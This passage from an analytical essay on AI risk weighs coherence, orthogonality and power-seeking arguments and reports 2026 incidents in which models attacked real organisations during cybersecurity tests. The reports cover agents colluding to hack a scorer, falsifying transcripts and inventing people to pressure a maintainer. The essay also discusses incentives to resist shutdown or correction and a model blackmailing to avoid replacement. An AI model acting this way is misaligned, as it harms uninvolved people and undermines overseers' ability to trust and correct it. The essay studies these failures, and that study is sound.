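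Thornley showed that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can think ahead. Such an agent wouldn't make the first trade if it saw that every later option was worse than what it had. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts, Sami Petersen then worked out a formal rule of this kind that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences anyway. They ask only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences consistently.

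Completeness also matters to the other three axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has given the most thorough defence of money-pump arguments, argues for completeness first and then uses it to argue for the others.

### Whether any theorem closes the gap

Thornley also made a broader claim, that there are no coherence theorems. By this he meant that no theorem shows that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He went through the results that people usually cite:

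| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms are equivalent to maximising expected utility | It doesn't concern dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Same |
| Dutch book arguments | Credences that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets it is certain to lose | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
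| Complete class theorem | Given complete and transitive preferences, avoiding dominated strategies requires maximising expected utility | It assumes completeness and transitivity |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money overall. For example, someone might have a credence of 60% that it will rain tomorrow and 60% that it won't, and so pay 60p for each of two bets, one on rain and one on no rain, that pay £1 if they win. The two bets cost £1.20 and pay out £1 whatever the weather. This is a reason to keep one's credences consistent, but it has no bearing on what an agent wants.

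In the comments on Thornley's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the mistake harmless. He argued that people who describe a theorem in plain English always leave out some assumptions, and that the complete class theorem does give the desired result if completeness and transitivity are assumed. Thornley replied that those two axioms are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to prove. He was right, because an argument can't establish that an AI has complete preferences by assuming that it does.

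Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing step. He argued that when an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a cycle, and the agent won't object. But an agent following Thornley's policy would object to the last swap, and Yudkowsky didn't explain in his reply why a clever agent wouldn't adopt that policy.

Other readers noticed that the policy makes an agent's preferences look more complete over time. After giving up A+ for B, the graduate will refuse A, just as if she had preferred B to A all along. An agent that has made enough choices might therefore be hard to tell apart from a maximiser. This is a better objection, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because the agent's apparent preferences will depend on the order of the offers and nobody could deduce them in advance.

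### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the argument as a whole fails even if the money pump for completeness works. He suspects that this pump does work when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. His first objection is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome whether the chance of it is 10% or one in a billion. That may be a poor use of a penny, but the agent gets something it wants in return, so it isn't a guaranteed loss.

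Some researchers would deliberately build AI that violates continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes an AI that ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at other tasks. Thornley hopes to make AI easier to shut down by training it to have incomplete preferences. Both proposals would be pointless if every capable agent had to satisfy all four axioms.

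Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every possible money pump. A pump does harm only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and is able to offer the right trades. Fraudsters and blackmailers mostly use lies and threats, which work just as well on a perfect maximiser. Successful organisations often live with circular preferences. Suppose three company directors rank plans X, Y and Z as follows:

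- First director: X, Y, Z
- Second director: Y, Z, X
- Third director: Z, X, Y

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because such cycles rarely cause them much harm.

Consistency also takes a lot of computation. A world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has more than 10^30 possible states, and an exact maximiser would have to choose correctly across all of them. *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can follow the axioms exactly in a reasonable amount of time. An AI might do better to use its computing power to learn about the stock market, for example, because ignorance there is likely to harm it more than a gap in its preferences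 would.

Bales thinks a weaker argument might work. Developers and competition may push AI towards something like expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations where exploitation is common. But we could not predict what such an AI would do without also knowing what sort of goals it had.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah had made a more basic objection in 2018, which is that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define:

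U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot would do after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets the highest possible score at every moment, so it is a perfect maximiser of U, but it is also harmless. Even the agent that kept swapping fruit in a circle might be a maximiser, if it likes having a quince in the morning and an apple at night. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, because the traveller wanted the trip.

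The axioms restrict behaviour only once somebody has decided what counts as an outcome. Paying for trades that lead back to where the agent started is wasteful if outcomes are final states of the world, such as how much money the agent has at the end, but it needn't be if outcomes are entire histories. The theorem doesn't specify which kind of outcome to use, so the coherence argument needs a further premise, that the AI cares mainly about final states.

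There are good reasons to expect this of many systems. One defender of the coherence argument replied to Shah that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding good results, would remove a preference for going in circles. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies train AI and no longer follows from the mathematics. People can check it by examining training methods and the resulting systems.

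### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically require an AI to pursue goals, but argues that it makes goal pursuit more likely. She thinks Shah's objection puts too much weight on whether an outside observer could invent a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour, because the agent's preferences may conflict with each other even if such a function exists.

Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $1 more than for the original membership, can use the gym only in the evenings, and can't attend the classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, but if it actually wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how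 it weighs one against the other.

Under this pressure, the agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it or select better versions, or less wasteful agents may outcompete it. Grace expects the resulting agent to want a more consistent version of what it already wanted, and to be more effective at getting it because it no longer works against itself. She thinks the process would rarely produce something like the twitching robot.

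Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Grace notes that humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts lists conditions for an agent to correct itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to care, see the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. The pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

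### How consistent language models are

Researchers have started to measure consistency in language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models were more decisive and that a utility function described their choices better. It also found that the largest had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to some of the choices of seven models and used it to predict the rest, with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

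These results support Grace's side, but a forced choice can't reveal a gap in a model's preferences, because a model with no preference still has to pick something. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 statements from the *Utility Engineering* experiments, arranged seven versions of each from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A consistent model should never choose a more attractive version of a statement less often than a less attractive one.

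OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of cases, and reasoning before answering raised this to 59%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, passing in 54% of cases without reasoning and 74% with it. The test is strict, since a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Still, consistency didn't simply increase with model size, as *Utility Engineering* had suggested it would.

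A model's answers to a questionnaire may also be weak evidence of how it behaves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that outcomes the models ranked highly didn't reliably motivate them.

### The case without this premise

Without the coherence argument, nobody can deduce how a mind will behave just from its being advanced. This mostly affects the loss-of-control and extinction claims, because the deduction was supposed to cover future systems that nobody can test yet. People who make those claims now need evidence about how companies train AI systems and how those systems behave. The serious-harm claim never depended on the deduction, and Carlsmith had already tried to do without it.

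Engineers can still observe that trained agents pursue tasks persistently, and companies have commercial reasons to build agents that do. As Thornley stresses, an AI doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. A company can pollute a river even if its board votes for A over B, B over C and C over A. An AI with gaps and inconsistencies in its preferences could likewise pursue a goal well enough to come into conflict with people, depending on the goal and what achieving it requires.

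## Whether intelligence leaves goals open and goals lead to power

The coherence argument didn't show which goals an advanced AI would have or what it would do to achieve them. Two other theses might: the orthogonality thesis, which concerns goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns means. Each has a modest version that is easy to defend and stronger versions that would be alarming if true, and writers on AI risk have not always distinguished between them.

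### Possible, likely or the default

Bostrom claimed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. People have used his thesis to support claims of very different strength:

| Reading | Claim about a highly capable AI | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | It could have goals that are disastrous for people | A coherent description of such a mind |
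| Likely | There is a substantial chance that it will | Evidence about how developers build AI and what they get |
| Default | It almost certainly will, unless developers manage something very difficult | Evidence that development hardly ever produces acceptable goals |

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay written for the effective altruism movement, objects that people defend the possible reading and then talk as if they had established one of the others. Bostrom argued, for example, that humans resent free-riders and care about their reputations because they belong to a social species, and that an artificial mind need not do either. This is a good reason not to assume that every intelligent mind resembles ours, but it doesn't show how often an AI will turn out badly.

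The name adds to the confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a poll by the essay's author, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that people who use the term disagree about what it means.

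Defenders of the default reading often argue that people could live with only a tiny fraction of possible minds, so a mind picked at random would almost certainly be one they couldn't live with. But developers don't pick minds at random. Nearly all of them want an AI that leaves humanity alive, and the essay suggests that this could outweigh even great technical difficulty. They might also build systems for limited tasks instead of general planners, or find that a machine can't model social behaviour well without acquiring some real social feeling. The essay claims only that the vast number of possible minds doesn't rule these outcomes out.

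### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

Müller and Cannon's objection threatens even the claim that intelligence could possibly be combined with any goal. They define instrumental intelligence as skill at finding means to a given goal, and they accept that it can serve any goal. General intelligence, in their sense, is more like human intelligence and includes the ability to reconsider the goal. They argue that only a general intelligence could escape human control. A chess program that considers only the chessboard, for example, could not work out that seizing a power station would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could reason beyond the chessboard would not also consider whether winning matters.

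Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it won't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently never thinks that stabbing people hurts them, or that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the program the first set of thoughts but not the second.

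A defender of orthogonality can accept that the program has all these thoughts. A fraudster knows that his victims will suffer and uses what he knows about them to choose his lies. Similarly, the program could fully understand pain and give it no weight. To reject its goal, the program would need a standard for judging it, and its only standard may be the goal itself. In Müller and Cannon's own example of general intelligence, a foot soldier carries out orders, while a general keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. The general is more flexible, but her goal is still to win the war.

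Müller and Cannon consider a similar repair, in which an AI sees that its goal is wrong but has no motivation to change it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings a stronger motivation to act morally, while Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on this repair has to argue for it. That demand is fair when applied to the default reading, since people do sometimes give up goals after thinking about them. The possible reading requires only one coherent description of a mind that reflects on its goal and still pursues it.

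Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, make a related objection about language models. They see a contradiction in fearing an AI that is intelligent enough to handle any situation but can't see that a ruinous command is absurd. When a plan keeps failing, people can ask whether it made sense in the first place, and Archer and Suhendra consider this ability part of general intelligence. They call language models "plot extenders" because, in their view, the models continue a story that the context has already started and can't experience the story itself as absurd. So when an Anthropic model blackmails an employee to avoid replacement, they take this to show the limits of the model's generality.

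If this is right, today's models are less reassuring. A machine that can't question a ruinous command may carry it out, whether or not anyone calls it general or rogue. Archer and Suhendra would need to show that a system without this ability is also too weak to do much damage, but chess engines already beat every human without being able to judge whether a game is worth playing. They accept that AI poses risks and think people can control them. Their argument, if it works, gives reassurance about a machine that doesn't yet exist. Even that machine might question a command and then obey it, as many officials have done.

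### The moral realist's objection

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. Some of them expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths, just as it would discover mathematical ones, and to act on them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. He seems irrational, even though he isn't wrong about any fact. If great intelligence includes the kind of rationality he lacks, a superintelligence might see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing.

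But the man could be brilliant at predicting and planning, the abilities that would make an AI powerful. An AI that got its mathematics wrong would fail at many tasks, so training it to succeed tends to correct those errors. It could be mistaken about which goals are worth having without being any worse at achieving the goals it has. Even if the AI discovered the moral truth, it would also have to care about it. Bostrom doesn't need Hume's view here, because he can grant that moral beliefs provide some motivation and suppose that a stronger desire outweighs it.

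The moral truth might not favour us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't advocate it, and a superintelligence might find those arguments convincing. We also don't know how intelligent a machine must be before it gains moral insight. Moral realism gives some people a reason to lower their estimate of the danger, but they would be unwise to rely on it.

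### From useful to catastrophic

Suppose an AI does have a goal that people would reject, such as counting grains of sand. That may sound harmless, and instrumental convergence is meant to explain why it wouldn't be. According to Bostrom, certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad thinks this hides a gap, and separates three claims:

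- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

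The argument for human disempowerment needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but most arguments for that claim support only Goal Realization. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Pursuing something also doesn't mean pursuing it without limit, since most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

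An AI with a single goal would have no such scruples, but to say that it has a single goal is already to assume something about what it wants. Instrumental convergence was attractive because it seemed to let us predict an AI's behaviour when we know almost nothing about its goals.

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a similar weakness in Bostrom's claims about physical resources, which require that acquiring extreme amounts of them would promote almost any goal. Sharadin examines the leading philosophical accounts of what it is to promote a goal and argues that none supports this. He also notes that philosophers have used the same style of reasoning to reach much more optimistic conclusions. On one reading of Kant, people have a reason to want a world where people help each other, because beings with limited powers will sometimes need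 help, whatever their goals. An AI might have the same reason to cooperate if it depended on human electricians, but not if it needed nobody.

The most common way to fill the gap Thorstad identifies is to argue that companies will deploy misaligned AI and that misaligned AI will seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned without threatening anyone. To be catastrophic, it would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that people hardly mattered to it. AI systems have learned the wrong goal in practice. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when it was placed in surroundings with many keys. Thorstad points out that this was a very simple system and that its mistake was nowhere near catastrophic.

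Thorstad also tested an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it replied that it would not, and that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes instructions too literally to recognise what people mean. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real tools and a difficult task, because a system can recognise what people want and still do something else.

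### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. One illustration is a robot whose only options are to shut down, which leaves it in the end state Off, or to stay on and go to the Library, the Garden or the Workshop, where it remains.

Suppose the robot's goal consists of a reward for each of these four end states, and that all four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Off comes out best a quarter of the time, so three quarters of randomly drawn goals favour staying on. With n end states available to a robot that stays on, the formula is:

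P(staying on is best) = n ÷ (n + 1)

With 99 such states, the probability is 99%. Turner and colleagues don't need to assume a particular distribution, because they count the ways of rearranging the rewards. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four states. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18.

The general theorem also covers agents that keep moving between states and care less about later rewards. Roughly, it applies when the futures open to an agent that stays on include a relabelled copy of the futures open to one that shuts down. Then, however rewards are assigned to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour staying on as favour shutting down.

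Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that we can learn much from it about real AI. Suppose engineers replace Off with "Dreamland", a set of nine harmless states that the robot can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. Nine of the 12 end states are now in Dreamland, so three quarters of randomly drawn goals favour going there. If this sort of counting predicts what an AI will do, engineers can solve the shutdown problem by offering the AI Dreamland. If a clever AI would see that Dreamland is much like being off, then counting states doesn't predict its behaviour, either here or in the original case.

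Another difficulty is that training doesn't pick goals at random. Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1, robbing her −100, blackmailing her −150 and murdering her −500. If these values were shuffled among the four acts, helping her would rank highest in only six of the 24 possible arrangements. But it would be odd to conclude that he narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, since his upbringing didn't shuffle his values. Training doesn't shuffle an AI's values either, although it can certainly produce the wrong ones.

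Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed this difficulty in 2023. As Clark describes their result, an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. If the robot never had a chance to shut down during training, its training rewards don't determine how much it values Off. Their approach is more realistic than drawing the whole goal at random, but the result is about the goals that fit the training data and doesn't come from experiments. A real system might extend what it has learned to the new case sensibly.

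Finally, a robot that goes to the Library because it prefers it to Off has stayed on without disempowering anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this in their paper. The count also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A robot that values the Library at 1.01 and Off at 1 is included in the three quarters, though it would give up almost nothing to avoid being off.

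### What random desires favour

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are chosen at random. These desires can concern anything that could happen, including the AI's own actions, so the AI might dislike gathering resources as easily as it might want what they provide. In a one-off choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if the options are surviving and shutting down.

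Gallow does find some biases. When there are three or more options, the AI is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In one illustration, it chooses the most predictable of three options 38% of the time and the least predictable 29% of the time. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources or inventing technology leaves less to chance, and inventing technology may well leave more.

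The AI will also tend to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. It then compares the better of two outcomes with a single outcome. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the single outcome is the best only one time in three, so the AI keeps its desires two times in three. The same reasoning favours actions that leave more choices for later, which is why the robot in the earlier example usually stays on.

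A bias towards having more choices is still not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an AI that can stop and be safe or play Russian roulette, and that gets the same choice each time it survives. If there are up to ten rounds, it has 11 plans to choose from: stop before any one of the ten rounds, or play them all. Only one of these plans stops before the first round, so an AI equally likely to adopt any of them has a 10 in 11 chance of pulling the trigger in that round.

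Even a real bias toward an outcome may not make it probable. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow upholds only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject that one too in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

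One weakness of Gallow's result is its assumption that how much an AI likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other. Real desires follow patterns. For example, somebody who wants paperclips will want them in thousands of similar situations, and money or energy is useful because it helps in so many of them. Drawing desires at random without these patterns may miss part of what makes resources attractive. But building the patterns in means making assumptions about what an AI will want.

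### When power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He answers the title's question with a partial yes. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result is either a guaranteed outcome or a gamble between several. If one position offers every result that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to reach it.

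On this account, survival usually brings power because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died. Gallow can disagree because his AI may care about what it does as well as how things turn out. For such an AI, surviving and doing nothing isn't the same as being dead. The coherence argument raised the same question of whether an AI cares only about final outcomes or also about how they come about, and neither theorem settles it. Both authors assume that the AI maximises expected utility, though Tarsney says he doubts that every sufficiently capable agent must do so.

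He also proves that no ranking of every position by power could predict what all such agents will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one of them, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/3. In the other position it can raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. Compare an agent that is happy with all the outcomes but one and an agent that is happy with only one:

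| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance if it can raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with three of the four | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the outcome it dislikes, while the fussy agent prefers to make the one it wants more likely. Nobody can say which position will look more powerful to an agent without knowing something about its goals.

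The problem matters less if an AI could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything it chooses. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would find that attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many rivals, however, seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. How much instrumental convergence should worry us therefore depends partly on whether people let any system get close to absolute power.

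Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, or that aligning them will be hard. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would each agree to whatever any other suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) tries to do without the assumption of random goals. It considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if left alone, and thinks there is a 10% chance that people will intervene and reduce that by 60 units. Their power to intervene lowers its expected total by 6 units, so it would gain by removing that power if doing so took fewer than 6 units. It would also gain by halving the chance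 of intervention if that took fewer than 3. The same reasoning applies to many goals. It can even apply to an AI devoted to human welfare, which wouldn't want to kill people but might still want to manage the few who could overrule it.

Clark concedes that this shows an incentive and doesn't yet predict what agents will do. His argument also doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences of the kind Thornley hopes to train, and its conclusion can reverse for an agent that is unsure of its objective and wants people to correct it. Developers can try to build either kind, but they have to test whether they have succeeded, because Clark's argument doesn't show how common such agents will be.

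### A claim that needs neither thesis

A much weaker claim, that making a system more capable isn't enough to make it behave well, can partly replace both theses. If it's true, developers have to train for good behaviour and check that they got it. The claim doesn't require any view about how goals are distributed among possible minds or what most goals have in common.

Most of the critics can accept this. Archer and Suhendra think that today's models can't question their own plans. A moral realist who trusts superintelligence still has to live with the systems that come before it. Thorstad expects training to teach sophisticated AI what people value, but he agrees that some mistakes may escape detection. If human writing teaches a model decent values along with physics and programming, developers are fortunate in their training data, but they would still have to check that the model acts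 on those values when a task is hard or nobody is watching.

The weak claim alone doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since something can lack good values and still be harmless, as a calculator is. To support the serious-harm claim, it needs the further premises that developers are giving AI systems the means to do great damage and that training and checking often fail. The loss-of-control claim also needs evidence that people could lose the ability to correct those failures. The weak claim gives very little support to the extinction claim because it gives no reason to think that catastrophe is the default outcome.

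## The engineering argument: systems that exceed their instructions

If making a system more capable isn't enough to make it behave well, developers have to find out how it behaves by running it. In 2026 several of them discovered that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. These discoveries support an argument that an engineer could accept without any theory of what advanced minds want:

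- Premise: AI systems sometimes pursue a task in ways their makers would forbid.
- Premise: testing before release misses some of this behaviour.
- Premise: the systems are becoming more capable and gaining access to more of what people depend on.
- Conclusion: people should expect serious harm unless methods improve.

No premise mentions utility, credences or final goals. "Expect" has its everyday sense here and doesn't require a numerical probability. "Pursue" can mean that a model keeps taking steps towards finishing the task after the permitted routes have failed, which anyone can check in the logs, and it needn't imply that the model wants anything. Archer and Suhendra, who attribute such behaviour to the models' lack of general intelligence, could accept the premise unchanged.

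The argument's conclusion is the serious-harm claim. None of the failures of 2026 did harm on the scale of a major disaster, so the argument depends heavily on its third premise, which implies that similar failures will matter more as systems become more capable and have wider reach. Showing that such failures could grow into a catastrophe would require a further argument.

### Break-ins during tests

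Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers use these exercises to learn how much damage a model could do, so they switch off the filters that normally stop it from carrying out attacks.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which record a model's actions and written reasoning. An automated first pass picked out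 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The incidents involved seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise anyway, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it realised the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. When Anthropic published its July report,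 it had been able to reach only two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience the same month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer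 refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

The largest incident began on July 8, when OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks from the ExploitGym collection to tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through many steps on their own. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

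Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in ExploitGym. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried it out anyway. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, though only in small trials that were easy to spot. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as not intended for release.

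For the inquiry, two staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and one researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They covered only the week from July 7 to 13 and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary under the same title that the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the break-in. He also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

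The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies.

### Whether the models believed they were in a simulation

At first Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Since September Anthropic has called the behaviour misaligned and attributed it to biased reasoning and recklessness.

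The change came from experiments in which researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it partway through its run. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of the model pieces of the original evidence without the rest of the run. Those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

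*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar experiment on the UK AISI incident. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once, the model continues from a written summary of its progress. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They simulated everything that followed, so nobody could be harmed. Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

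Five other models often showed the same mismatch between answers and actions. This makes GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad, that it wouldn't give people tumours in order to cure cancer, less reassuring.

Mythos 5's errors also all favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model made such errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the model was probably motivated to finish the task. Their evidence comes largely from what the models wrote, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

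To measure how common the behaviour was, the same team gave eight models 100 simulated challenges in which a model could attack somebody unconnected with the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
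| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it thought an attack would be too difficult. The rate among Anthropic's models fell sharply after Mythos 5, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall reflects better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the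 results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing in roughly 30%. The newer models were willing only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

### How training could produce this

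Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. One well-known way this can go wrong is reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It found a lagoon where it could hit the same targets over and over, and it outscored human players without ever finishing the race.

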